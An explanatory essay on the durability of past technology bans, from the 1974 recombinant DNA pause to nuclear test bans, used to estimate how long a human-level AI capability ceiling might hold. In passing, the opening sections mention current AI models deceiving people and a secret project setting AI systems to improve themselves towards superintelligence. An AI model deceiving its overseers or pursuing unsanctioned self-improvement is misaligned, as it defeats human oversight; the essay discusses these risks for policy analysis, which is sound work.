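# How long technology bans have lasted, and what that suggests for a ceiling on AI capability

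## The question of how long an AI ceiling could hold

A human-level AI ceiling is an enforced agreement or law that stops AI developers from making systems much more capable than skilled humans across most work. Systems below the ceiling would stay legal to sell and use. The ceiling would rule out artificial superintelligence (ASI), which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The paper distinguishes ASI from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which performs at human level across all cognitive domains. A human-level ceiling would sit roughly between the two. No government has adopted one.

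Supporters of such a ceiling want the extra years it would provide. Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that nobody yet knows how to align advanced AI, or make it pursue the goals people intend. They also expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a mistake. If they are right, researchers have to solve alignment before anyone builds those systems. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, said in an interview for Axios' *First look* (2026) that delay also gives society more time to prepare and to solve the problems that superintelligence raises.

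A ceiling at human level would leave researchers with stronger systems to study than a much lower one would. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks this makes a large difference. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time could neither act coherently in the world nor deceive anyone to a significant degree, and studying them would have taught little about dangerous ones. He considers current models a rich source of evidence on how AI development goes wrong. However, a pause at human level may be harder to hold than an earlier one, since systems at that level could do much of the AI research themselves.

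How long the ceiling lasts matters as much as whether it exists. If the safety research needs ten years and the ceiling fails after three, its supporters have only three years of research, and the race starts again, possibly in a worse form. Forethought raises this worry in *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a response to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which sets out the deal the group would like to see between the United States and China. Under this deal, called Plan A, companies keep improving AI slowly, publish their research and continue building data centres. Forethought argues that computing power and software would then accumulate in more and more companies and countries, so if the deal broke down, the race to superintelligence would be much faster and more dangerous than if nobody had made the deal. It says a single project that secretly set AI systems to improving AI systems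 could reach superintelligence within a week, and fear of such a project would tempt others to go first.

How long a deal is likely to last also affects what kind of deal to seek. The AI Futures Project advises readers to favour Plan S, a full halt to work on more capable AI, over Plan A if they think the deal will be stable and scaling early in the deal would add little to safety. It advises those who expect an unstable deal, and who think more capable AI would help safety research, to favour Plan A. This advice is reproduced in *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, an unofficial digest. The group itself expects that even a well-run Plan S "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so". The disagreement about how much AI progress to allow during a slowdown therefore depends partly on a guess about how long states keep this kind of promise.

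It is also possible to overestimate the importance of how long a ceiling lasts. According to *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the effort that goes into safety during a slowdown matters more than the time alone. That seems right, since ten years in which developers do little safety work could be worth less than three in which they do a lot. But a ceiling no longer gives developers time for safety work once it fails, and according to the post, the breakdown of a deal is a bigger and more neglected danger than secret projects.

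### How long the proposals would hold AI back

Scher and colleagues ask for the longest halt. Under their November 2025 draft treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict research that advances towards superintelligence. The coalition would stop progress somewhat below a human-level ceiling, before anyone creates AGI systems that could automate AI research. The halt has no set end date and would last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which Scher and colleagues describe as "potentially decades".

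In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke (2026) gives the most specific timeline. Finke assumes an agreement between China and the member states of NATO that caps training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train an AI system. The agreement would end after five years. During that time, a new organisation would draw up the conditions for safely raising the cap, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

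Finke would also let any party leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and Finke wants the signatories to have time to react if an outsider starts to build one. Four months is short for an international agreement, at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau examined in an earlier study. So although the planned term is five years, a party that fears a rival's exit can count on much less. Finke also warns that developers who felt sure the parties would not renew could spend the last years of the fixed term preparing for a sprint.

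*AI 2040* falls between these two. In the scenario, the United States and China strike their deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. *AI 2040*, the post that announced the scenario (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), gives 2030 as the date without a deal, so the delay is ten years. Thomas Larsen told Axios that the aim was to spread the development over "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. Plan A begins with a pause, after which AI keeps improving, so the scenario is closer to a slowdown than to a fixed limit on capability.

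Amodei asked for much less in September 2026. He wrote that if slowing down gave developers "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and they used that time for alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. He called this pacing and said explicitly that he did not mean a halt. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating the time at which AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction.

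In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published by the end of November, Amodei outlined legislation that would include a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly stronger new model to improve later ones. Anthropic would try a 14-day period on its own. He again called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", saying that authoritarian states might then build it first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely.

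The replies came within two days. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who had already called for a full stop, treated the 14 days as close to nothing in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project was more welcoming. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he modelled a waiting period of 60 to 90 days that begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which he calls a generous assumption. In the median result, AI systems fully automated AI research about two months later than otherwise, and nearly all white-collar work 3.5 to 5 months later. With a 14-day wait, the delays shrank to about two and four weeks respectively. Lifland stresses the uncertainty of these figures, and they come from a group that wants a longer slowdown. Even without the model, though, it is clear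 that a wait of weeks gains only weeks or months. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low takes "many years of slowdown", and that the United States would need China's agreement for this because its lead is much shorter than that.

These numbers do not all measure the same thing. Amodei's year or two is the extra time before dangerous systems arrive, while Finke's five years is how long a rule stays in force. Finke points out that AI would keep improving under a compute cap through better data and algorithms, so a rule could last its full term and delay dangerous systems by less than that. A permanent waiting period would be an extreme case, with a rule in force for decades and a delay of some months.

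They also differ in what they demand of the parties. A moratorium is a halt meant to be temporary, and Finke's agreement is clearly one. A ban is a prohibition with no planned end date. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose is near the border between the two, since they want to lift it one day but cannot say when. If past agreements of this kind usually lasted at least five years but seldom twenty, Finke's plan would look realistic, and Scher and colleagues would need to give a reason to expect theirs to last longer.

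### Predicting from past bans

The AI Futures Project supports its doubts about a full halt by remarking that treaties cannot last forever, and it offers one arms-control example. One example shows that a treaty can end, but not how likely that is. To estimate the likelihood, a forecaster collects past cases that seem similar enough to the present one to predict from, which are called a reference class. The base rate is how often, or how fast, an outcome occurred within that class. If three of ten comparable bans had collapsed within five years, the base rate of collapse within five years would be 30 percent. A forecaster would start from that figure for an eleventh ban, then adjust it up or down based on the facts of that ban.

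It is hard to decide which past bans are similar enough to an AI ceiling to count. A ceiling resembles an arms treaty because rival states would fear that the other side might gain a military advantage. It also resembles a research moratorium because AI capability is partly the work of scientists, and if the parties write it as a cap on compute, it resembles treaties that set numerical limits. Each comparison brings in different cases and may give a different base rate. Calculation can't settle which comparison to use, so it is best to try each one and see how much the answer changes.

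Bans that still hold cause another problem, because their final length is unknown. A ban that began fifty years ago and still stands has lasted at least fifty years, and statisticians call such a case censored. Suppose that, of three bans in a class, two ended after five and ten years and the third still stands at fifty. Dropping the third gives an average of 7.5 years, which makes bans look more fragile than they are. Treating it as if it ended today gives nearly 22 years, which is still too low because the ban has not ended. The usual remedy is to estimate a hazard rate, the chance that a ban still holding at the start of a year fails during that year, because every year that a surviving ban has lasted then counts as evidence.

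### Three lengths for one ban

The average length of past bans depends on when each ban is counted as over, and there are at least three defensible ways to decide that. A ban's legal duration runs from its adoption until those who adopted it formally end, replace or abandon it. Its duration among the parties runs until one of them breaks it, openly or in secret, as far as anyone now knows. Its worldwide duration runs until anyone, party or not, is known to have done the restricted thing.

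In a hypothetical treaty, thirty states promise in 1990 not to build a certain kind of underwater drone. A state that never signed builds one in 1994. In 1998 one of the signatories begins a secret programme, which a defector exposes in 2006. In 2015 the signatories replace the treaty with looser rules. The treaty was legally in force for 25 years, all its parties complied for eight, and no state built the drone for four. An optimist and a pessimist could therefore each quote a different, correct figure for how long the ban lasted.

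The secret programme shows how much the last two counts depend on which breaches are known. The ban's life among the parties ends in 1998, when the breach happened, but nobody outside the programme knew this until 2006. An observer in 2005 would have recorded fifteen years of compliance and marked the ban as a censored case. Some bans that seem to be holding now may also have been secretly breached.

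A ban's worldwide life can never be longer than its life among the parties, because a violation by any party ends both. Its legal life is often the longest, since a broken treaty can stay on the books for decades, but it can also end first if the parties drop a rule that all of them have kept.

For an AI ceiling, the worldwide life comes closest to the number of safe years, because one superintelligent system built anywhere would defeat the ceiling's purpose. Scher and colleagues make this point about incomplete agreements. They estimate that the United States would gain around six months by pausing alone before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pact between the two countries without enforcement elsewhere would probably be undone by the next closest developer in a couple of years. They add that nobody knows how long it would take to get from today's frontier to superintelligence. The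 worldwide count can be too harsh, though, because the first forbidden training run might be small or might fail, and the ceiling could remain mostly effective afterward.

### Which bans to compare

Writers on AI often cite a few precedents. The oldest from the laboratory is the pause on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. Others are the limits on nuclear test explosions, the Biological Weapons Convention, and the prohibitions on human cloning and on heritable gene editing, which changes embryos in ways that their descendants inherit. The precedents that look most like a cap on training compute are the treaties that set ceilings on warships, missile defences and nuclear warheads. Finke's survey of eight comparable agreements includes the Biological Weapons Convention and all three kinds of ceiling. Finke notes that none of the eight sets criteria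 for ending the whole treaty. Instead, they mainly cover the case of a state that wants to leave before the treaty has reached its goal.

These cases are familiar, and they also ended or held in different ways. Safety rules replaced one, states broke, narrowed or abandoned others, and some still stand. That variety helps show why a ban lasts, which a set of failures alone could not. The cases are still a poor random sample, because people remember bans that produced a scandal or a famous success and forget the dull ones that everybody obeyed, as well as the proposals that no state ever signed. The effect on the base rate is hard to judge. Forgotten successes would make the true record better than the famous cases suggest. The unsigned proposals bear on a different risk, that a ceiling never comes into force, which cannot be measured by counting how long bans last.

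## Recombinant DNA: a pause replaced by safety rules

Researchers usually make recombinant DNA by attaching a piece of one organism's DNA to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy when they divide. They then put the plasmid into a bacterium, whose descendants carry the foreign gene and may make the protein it codes for. Companies later produced human insulin this way. In the early 1970s nobody knew whether some of these altered bacteria would be dangerous, so biologists agreed to put off certain experiments while they worked that out.

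### One laboratory stops, then a whole field

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a doctoral student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from SV40, a virus that causes cancer in hamster cells, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. She described the plan that June in a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, feared the bacteria might cause cancer in people and urged Berg to stop. Pollack and Cobb (2022) recall in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* that Pollack and a colleague, Joseph Sambrook, also drafted a public warning but never sent it.

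Berg saw no real danger at first. In October 1971 his laboratory joined SV40 DNA to a bacterial plasmid in a test tube, making the first recombinant molecule from two unrelated species. That winter, after consulting the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, he suspended the work. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that nobody in the laboratory tried to put the molecule into a living cell. In 1972 Mertz found a much easier way to join DNA and used it to make SV40 molecules that could in theory have multiplied in bacteria. At a meeting that August, someone asked whether she had tried this, and she said she had sterilised the molecules instead.

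Berg's halt applied only to his own laboratory, and Mertz's method had been published. In March 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) joined antibiotic-resistance plasmids and got *E. coli* to copy the combined DNA. Yi argues that Stanford's suspension of the tumour-virus work gave Cohen and Boyer their opportunity, because they used non-viral material. Boyer announced the result at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, held from 11 to 15 June 1973. Some scientists there were alarmed, and the two chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote to the National Academy of Sciences to ask for an expert panel. By October, Cohen, Boyer and John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had put frog DNA into bacteria.

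By then, other laboratories were requesting plasmids, some of them for the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up two years earlier. Berg told Time he was "really shocked" (*DOOMSDAY*). His laboratory had kept its promise, but without a wider agreement, that promise would probably have delayed the experiment by only two or three years.

The Academy put Berg in charge of its panel, which met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 17 April 1974. On 26 July eleven scientists, including Cohen and Boyer, published what biologists now call the Berg letter. In it, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

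- Type 1: making new plasmids that might bring resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, into bacterial strains that lacked them, or that combined resistances in ways not found in nature.
- Type 2: linking DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

The signatories asked scientists to weigh carefully any plans to join ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA, as Morrow had done with the frog, but did not ask them to stop. They asked the director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to consider setting up an advisory committee, and they called for an international meeting early in 1975. They admitted that the risk was potential rather than demonstrated, and that the deferral would mean losing some worthwhile experiments. They said it could end once scientists had either better evaluated the hazards or found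 adequate methods of stopping the molecules from spreading.

### Containment replaces the pause

The meeting was held from 24 to 27 February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with about 150 participants. Most were molecular biologists, but the organisers also invited a few lawyers and 16 journalists. The decision to resume was not unanimous. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recorded the agreement that most of the work should proceed with appropriate safeguards.

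The participants had learned little about the hazards in the meantime. Berg and colleagues wrote that scientists knew little about whether laboratory bacteria survive outside, and even less about whether foreign DNA would help them survive. But participants realised that they could construct bacteria and plasmids that would barely multiply outside a laboratory, which could make the experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. The pause therefore ended under the letter's condition about preventing spread.

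Under the new approach, the containment for each experiment would match its estimated risk as closely as possible. The statement set out four levels. At the lowest, researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat, drink or smoke at the bench. At the highest, they worked behind air locks, changed clothes and showered on leaving, and used only hosts and plasmids rigorously tested for their inability to spread.

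The conference allowed some of the deferred experiments to go ahead. Researchers could now extend the antibiotic resistance of established human pathogens under moderate or high containment. They could also link animal-virus DNA to plasmids under moderate containment, though in most cases only in weakened hosts. Biologists were still developing those hosts, so some of the permitted virus experiments must have had to wait. Work with toxin genes remained deferred, and the conference also deferred copying DNA from highly pathogenic organisms and growing more than ten litres of any culture that could make a harmful product.

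Guttinger (2017), in *Trust in Science*, describes this as a two-step strategy. Researchers first separate the laboratory from the outside world, then use the protected space to find out how dangerous the work is. A plain pause makes this harder because it stops the experiments that would show whether the pause is necessary. Guttinger quotes one participant, Philippe Kourilsky, who asked how anyone could determine the reality "without taking a minimum of risk". Biologists who called for a halt to heritable gene editing in 2015 took Asilomar as their model.

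On 23 June 1976, NIH released guidelines that turned the Asilomar principles into detailed rules (NIH 1976). They took effect that day for NIH's own laboratories and for everyone working under its grants and contracts. Researchers had to meet a physical containment standard, from P1 (ordinary good practice) to P4 (air locks and showers), and a biological one, from EK1 to EK3. At EK2, they had to use bacteria so weakened that on average only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

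NIH then loosened the rules. It completed a major revision in December 1978, and in January 1980 it lowered the physical containment required for many experiments with *E. coli* K-12, the weak laboratory strain that scientists used in about 80 percent of all studies, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

Part of the reason was that the feared harms had not appeared. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, think the fears at Asilomar were greatly overstated. Biologists had also discovered introns, stretches of DNA that interrupt the genes of higher organisms. Bacteria can't process introns, so they seemed unlikely to make proteins from natural animal genes. Guttinger thinks it is still an open question whether researchers have done the right kind of experiments to establish safety, although most of his examples concern genetically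 modified organisms in general, including crops.

Commercial use was also approaching. Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson had founded Genentech in April 1976. The guidelines required a P4 laboratory for copying the human insulin gene. To avoid this requirement, Boyer arranged in February 1977 for chemists at the City of Hope hospital in California to build the gene artificially. The guidelines dealt with the danger of unknown fragments of natural DNA, so this route avoided them. Genentech's bacteria were making insulin by September 1978, three months before NIH revised the rules. It is unclear how much commercial pressure contributed to the loosening, but the P4 requirement was no longer holding back Genentech, which had the most obvious reason to want it removed.

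The pause of some months led to guidelines that have now lasted fifty years. Universities and other institutions that take NIH money must still follow them, and regulators elsewhere used them as a starting point for many of their own rules (Beeckman and Rüdelsheim, 2020, *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*).

### How long the pause lasted, and whether anyone broke it

The length of the pause depends on which event ended it.

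| Event taken as the end | Date | Time since the Berg letter |
|---|---|---|
| The conference agrees that most work should proceed | 27 February 1975 | 7 months |
| The Academy's life-sciences committee approves the final statement | 20 May 1975 | 10 months |
| The NIH guidelines take effect | 23 June 1976 | 23 months |
| NIH completes its first major loosening of the rules | December 1978 | about 4 years 5 months |

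The best figure for the blanket pause is seven months, because after February 1975 scientists could do most of the deferred work if they had suitable facilities. The Asilomar conference urged them to follow its statement until national bodies produced their own rules. The 23-month figure applies to a cautious laboratory that waited for official permission. The figure of more than four years covers the time under strict control rather than a pause. Counting from Berg's private halt in the winter of 1971 gives a little over three years to Asilomar, but for most of that time the halt covered only one laboratory.

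No one has documented a breach of the pause. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, scientists observed it universally, although many had protested. This is limited evidence of full compliance, because the pause was voluntary, no inspectors checked, and a scientist who had secretly done a forbidden experiment would have had every reason not to publish it. Still, the pause lasted only seven months, which left little time for a secret breach, and the field was small enough for rumours to spread.

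Once the rules were binding, researchers competing for a commercial prize soon broke them. In January 1977, less than seven months after the guidelines took effect, Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher at UCSF, began copying the rat insulin gene with a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified, thinking NIH had approved it. Yi reports that the team discovered the mistake on 4 February, kept working with the bacteria until early March, and eventually destroyed them. Some people later suspected that the team had not done its published experiment as described, because it finished the experiment only three weeks after NIH certified the plasmid named in the paper. A researcher observing Boyer's laboratory at the time reported that among the young scientists racing for the gene "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

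### Why scientists kept to it

One reason is that very few people controlled the materials. Boyer's laboratory was a major source of EcoRI, the enzyme that made joining DNA easy, and Cohen had the plasmid that had carried the first foreign genes into bacteria. Both men signed the letter. Requests for plasmids also revealed early on who was planning which experiments, and those requests led to the 1974 warning about tumour viruses.

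The pause was also easy to comply with. It covered two types of experiment, and the letter said when scientists would meet to reconsider it, so a laboratory that complied could expect to lose months and could do other recombinant work in the meantime. Nobody was yet selling a product. Stanford applied for a patent on the Cohen–Boyer technique in November 1974, four months into the pause, but the application required no new experiments and mattered more for its effect on trust. Morrow and others complained to Cohen, Boyer and the university's lawyer when they learned that the patent claims left them out. Berg worried that publicity about the patent might derail the safety discussion, and most participants arrived at Asilomar without knowing about the application.

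Scientists also feared what might happen if they did nothing. Berg later wrote, in a passage Guttinger quotes, that they had feared a public debate "would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". Federal, state and local legislators did propose legal controls during the 1970s. No national law passed, although a few places regulated the research themselves.

Funders' leverage explains compliance with the guidelines better than it explains the pause. NIH was the main funder of the research, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, and after June 1976 it could withhold money from anyone who ignored the rules. The 1974 pause was only a request from eminent colleagues, with no funding condition attached. The guidelines did not apply to private companies. Many complied voluntarily, though complying could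 also mean finding work that the rules did not cover, as Genentech did with its artificial gene.

Historians dispute the familiar story that responsible scientists noticed a danger and stopped until they had dealt with it. Yi stresses the commercial interests growing around the technique even before the conference. Brandt (2025), in *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, argues that the public debate began before Asilomar. People in the United States and West Germany had argued since the early 1960s about cloning and the genetic remaking of humans, and the conference narrowed that argument to laboratory safety. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* traces European discussion of the risks to a 1971 summer school in Sicily where Berg lectured, two years before the Gordon Conference. Leber (2025), in *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape*, thinks historians have exaggerated the importance of a dispute in Cambridge,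 Massachusetts, which an oral-history archive at MIT had documented unusually well. The city council there held hearings in 1976 about a planned Harvard laboratory and passed the country's first local ordinance on this research in 1977.

The pause probably worked partly because the organisers kept the most divisive subjects off the agenda. At the opening session David Baltimore, a virologist and one of the organisers, ruled out discussion of human genetic engineering and military uses. The planners considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and who controls research, but did not. The critics see this as a failure of democracy, and they may be right. Leaving these subjects out probably also made it easier to reach agreement in three and a half days.

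### Two later pauses on dangerous viruses

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for humans. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections. On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other scientists announced in *Science* and *Nature* that they would stop such work for 60 days to give governments and the public time to discuss it.

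The pause lasted 369 days. On 23 January 2013, 40 researchers declared it over, but only for countries that had settled the conditions for doing the work safely. They told laboratories in the United States, and US-funded laboratories abroad, to wait for the US government's rules, which came the following month. No breach of the pause is on record. As with recombinant DNA, nearly everyone who could do the experiments had agreed to stop.

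The second pause came from a funder, the US government, and covered gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen a new or stronger ability, such as spreading more easily between mammals. On 17 October 2014, after a summer of accidents with anthrax and bird flu in federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for such research on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe respiratory diseases. It also asked scientists who already had federal funding for this work to stop voluntarily. The pause was to last until a review produced a policy, which officials hoped to have in 2015. It ended on 19 December 2017, when the health department introduced a framework under which a panel reviews risky proposals before NIH funds them.

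The gain-of-function pause was less complete than the H5N1 pause, partly by design. NIH initially stopped 21 projects and then let ten of them continue. Laboratories abroad that did not use American money could go on as before. Critics also argue that experiments on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which NIH was partly funding, fell under the pause. NIH judged at the time that they did not. A forecaster judging whether the parties kept this pause has to decide what counts as gain-of-function research.

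The rules that replaced it later became stricter, unlike those for recombinant DNA. After the COVID-19 pandemic and the argument over its origin, the US government wrote a broader policy in 2024, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered agencies to replace that policy within 120 days and to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research at least until they had done so. He also ended funding for this research in countries of concern, such as China and Iran. The deadline passed on 2 September 2025 without a new policy.

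| Pause | Planned length | Actual length |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Until a meeting early in 1975 | 7 months |
| H5N1 transmission, 2012–13 | 60 days | 369 days |
| US gain-of-function funding, 2014–17 | Roughly a year, until a new policy | 3 years 2 months |
| US gain-of-function funding, from May 2025 | 120 days, until a new policy | More than 120 days |

Only the recombinant DNA pause ended about when planned, and in that case the scientists wrote the first replacement rules themselves at a single conference. The other three pauses depended on governments, which were late. The delays lengthened those pauses because research was to stay stopped until the rules were written. Under Finke's proposed treaty, by contrast, the cap on training compute would lapse if the rules were late, unless the parties extended it. Keeping research stopped by default was easier to accept in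 the virus pauses because waiting affected a small number of laboratories, most of which depended on public money.

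## Nuclear test bans: broken, narrowed and still partly holding

Governments test nuclear weapons to find out whether a new design works, to check that an old one still works, and to learn what an explosion does to people, buildings and equipment. Eight countries have carried out about 2,055 tests since July 1945. The United States carried out 1,030, the Soviet Union 715, France 210, and China and Britain 45 each, according to Lendon's January 2026 CNN report, *Good news*.

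Rival governments have tried to stop or limit nuclear tests since the 1950s. Their bans resemble an AI ceiling more closely than the biologists' pauses do, because the parties were armed opponents who each feared that the other would gain an advantage. But a government could stop testing and keep every warhead it had, so these promises were easier to make than a promise to disarm.

### A halt without a treaty, 1958–61

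The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 atmospheric nuclear tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). The fallout, or radioactive debris, alarmed people around the world. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini atoll in the Pacific exploded with a force of about 15 megatons (15 million tons of TNT), almost double the predicted yield, and its fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

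In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing, but said it would be free to resume if the other powers did not stop too. The United States and Britain kept testing. That summer, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to work out whether a ban could be checked. They concluded that about 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (1,000 tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. On 22 August, the day after they finished, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the others did. Talks on a permanent ban would open on 31 October. All three countries carried out more tests before then, and the last Soviet test before the pause was on 3 November.

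The halt rested on public statements rather than a signed agreement, and each government attached its own conditions. At the end of December 1959 Eisenhower announced that the United States no longer considered itself bound but would give notice before testing, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, said his country would not resume testing unless the Western powers did.

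France had never joined the halt. It was building its own bomb, which it first tested on 13 February 1960, and it had tested three more times by the end of April 1961. The Soviet government warned in May that further French tests might compel it to test as well. On 30 August it announced that it would resume testing, and it did so on 1 September. France had not tested again since the warning, and neither the United States nor Britain had tested during the halt, so the French tests look more like a pretext than the cause. Burr and Montford stress the Soviet military's pressure on Khrushchev and the crisis then under way over West Berlin. Kennedy faced similar pressure from the Pentagon and the American weapons laboratories.

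Over the next three months the Soviet Union conducted 31 tests, including a 58-megaton explosion, the largest in history (JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*). It could hardly have organised so many tests within days of deciding to resume, so it must have been preparing for some time during the halt. Kennedy complained that the Soviets had resumed "without warning but after a great deal of preparation" (reprinted in Realtime1960s' *U.S. Resumes Atomic Testing with Underground Blast in Nevada*). The United States tested underground two weeks after the Soviet resumption and in the atmosphere from April 1962. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, which probably made up for much of the testing that the halt had prevented. The Soviet preparations are a precedent for Finke's worry that AI developers could spend the last years of a fixed-term cap preparing for a sprint.

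For nearly three years, the parties gave up the tests that would have shown whether new designs worked. But they kept making warheads, and the American stockpile roughly tripled between 1958 and 1961.

### A treaty for the tests that both sides could detect

The Geneva talks on a permanent ban failed mainly over inspections. Seismographs pick up both underground explosions and earthquakes, and in 1959 new American data suggested that telling them apart was harder than the scientists at Geneva had believed. (Burr and Montford note that this was a mistake.) The United States therefore wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors. It first had in mind about 20 inspections a year, and by early 1963 Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. Khrushchev would accept two or three. He saw inspectors as spies, and wrote in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a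 relatively weak position".

After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the American and Soviet governments both wanted an agreement, and they reached one by leaving out underground tests. Each side could detect tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water with its own instruments, so they no longer had to agree on inspectors. Negotiators in Moscow finished the text in ten days. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963, and it came into force on 10 October. It prohibits nuclear explosions in those three environments, as well as underground explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond the country's borders. It has no end date.

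A ban survives by narrowing when its parties exempt the activities they most want to continue, or cannot check, and keep banning the rest. Narrowing the test ban also won over opponents in the United States. In April 1963, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that the country needed "an energetic test program in all environments" to keep its superiority. They accepted the treaty once the White House met their conditions on continued testing and better monitoring, and the Senate approved it 80 to 19.

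Testing then moved underground, and most of the world's nuclear tests came after 1963. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped the superpowers develop new weapons by making underground testing routine. The parties gave up their cheapest way of testing and explosions on the scale of the 58-megaton bomb, which spared everyone a great deal of fallout. In 2001 a US government study tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

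Kennedy also wanted the treaty to put pressure on China, which was close to its first bomb. His advisers had discussed joint military action with the Soviet Union against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest. China tested its first bomb in the atmosphere on 16 October 1964, 14 months after the signing. France, which also refused to sign, tested in the atmosphere over the Pacific from 1966 to 1974, and China continued until October 1980. Both now abide by the treaty's provisions without having signed it, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. No country has openly tested in the atmosphere since 1980.

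The parties' own compliance is harder to judge. In January 1965 the Soviet Union used a nuclear explosion to dig a reservoir in Kazakhstan, and some of the debris drifted as far as Japan. The United States protested, and the Soviet Union replied that the amount was insignificant. On a literal reading of the treaty, a party had broken it after 17 months. Then in September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic, the usual signature of a nuclear explosion in the air. Many analysts suspect a secret test by Israel, perhaps with South African help, and both countries were parties. A White House panel thought the signal was probably not a nuclear explosion. If it was, the treaty lasted 16 years before a party deliberately broke its main rule. Otherwise, the parties have kept that rule for 63 years.

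### A limit on size, and a halt that nobody joined

In July 1974 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit applied from 31 March 1976, and both countries set off larger explosions before that date. Both then said they would respect the limit, although the treaty did not enter into force until December 1990.

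*The return of nuclear testing?*, a post by Michael Krepon on Arms Control Wonk, recounts that the treaty was stuck in the US Senate for much of that time because of arguments over Soviet cheating. The arguments arose because American analysts estimated the size of Soviet explosions from distant seismic records, using what they knew of their own tests in Nevada. The rock beneath Nevada absorbs more of the energy than the rock beneath the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, so a Soviet explosion looked larger than an American one of the same force. Some tests that seemed to exceed the limit probably did not. In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's test site with on-site instruments. The two governments then agreed on new verification rules, and the Senate approved the treaty.

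The 150-kiloton limit prevented the laboratories from testing their largest warheads at full force. Designers tested them at reduced force and calculated the rest, so the United States and the Soviet Union continued to deploy warheads well above the limit. China was not a party, and in November 1976, less than eight months after the limit began to apply, it exploded a bomb of about four megatons. Neither the United States nor Russia has tested at all since 1992, so the limit has not been needed to restrain either country, and the years since then are weak evidence that a numerical limit can last that long.

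On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear testing and invited the United States to do the same. He extended this unilateral halt several times. In 1986 his government let American scientists from the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private organisation, place seismometers near the test site in Kazakhstan, although Khrushchev had resisted foreign inspectors two decades earlier.

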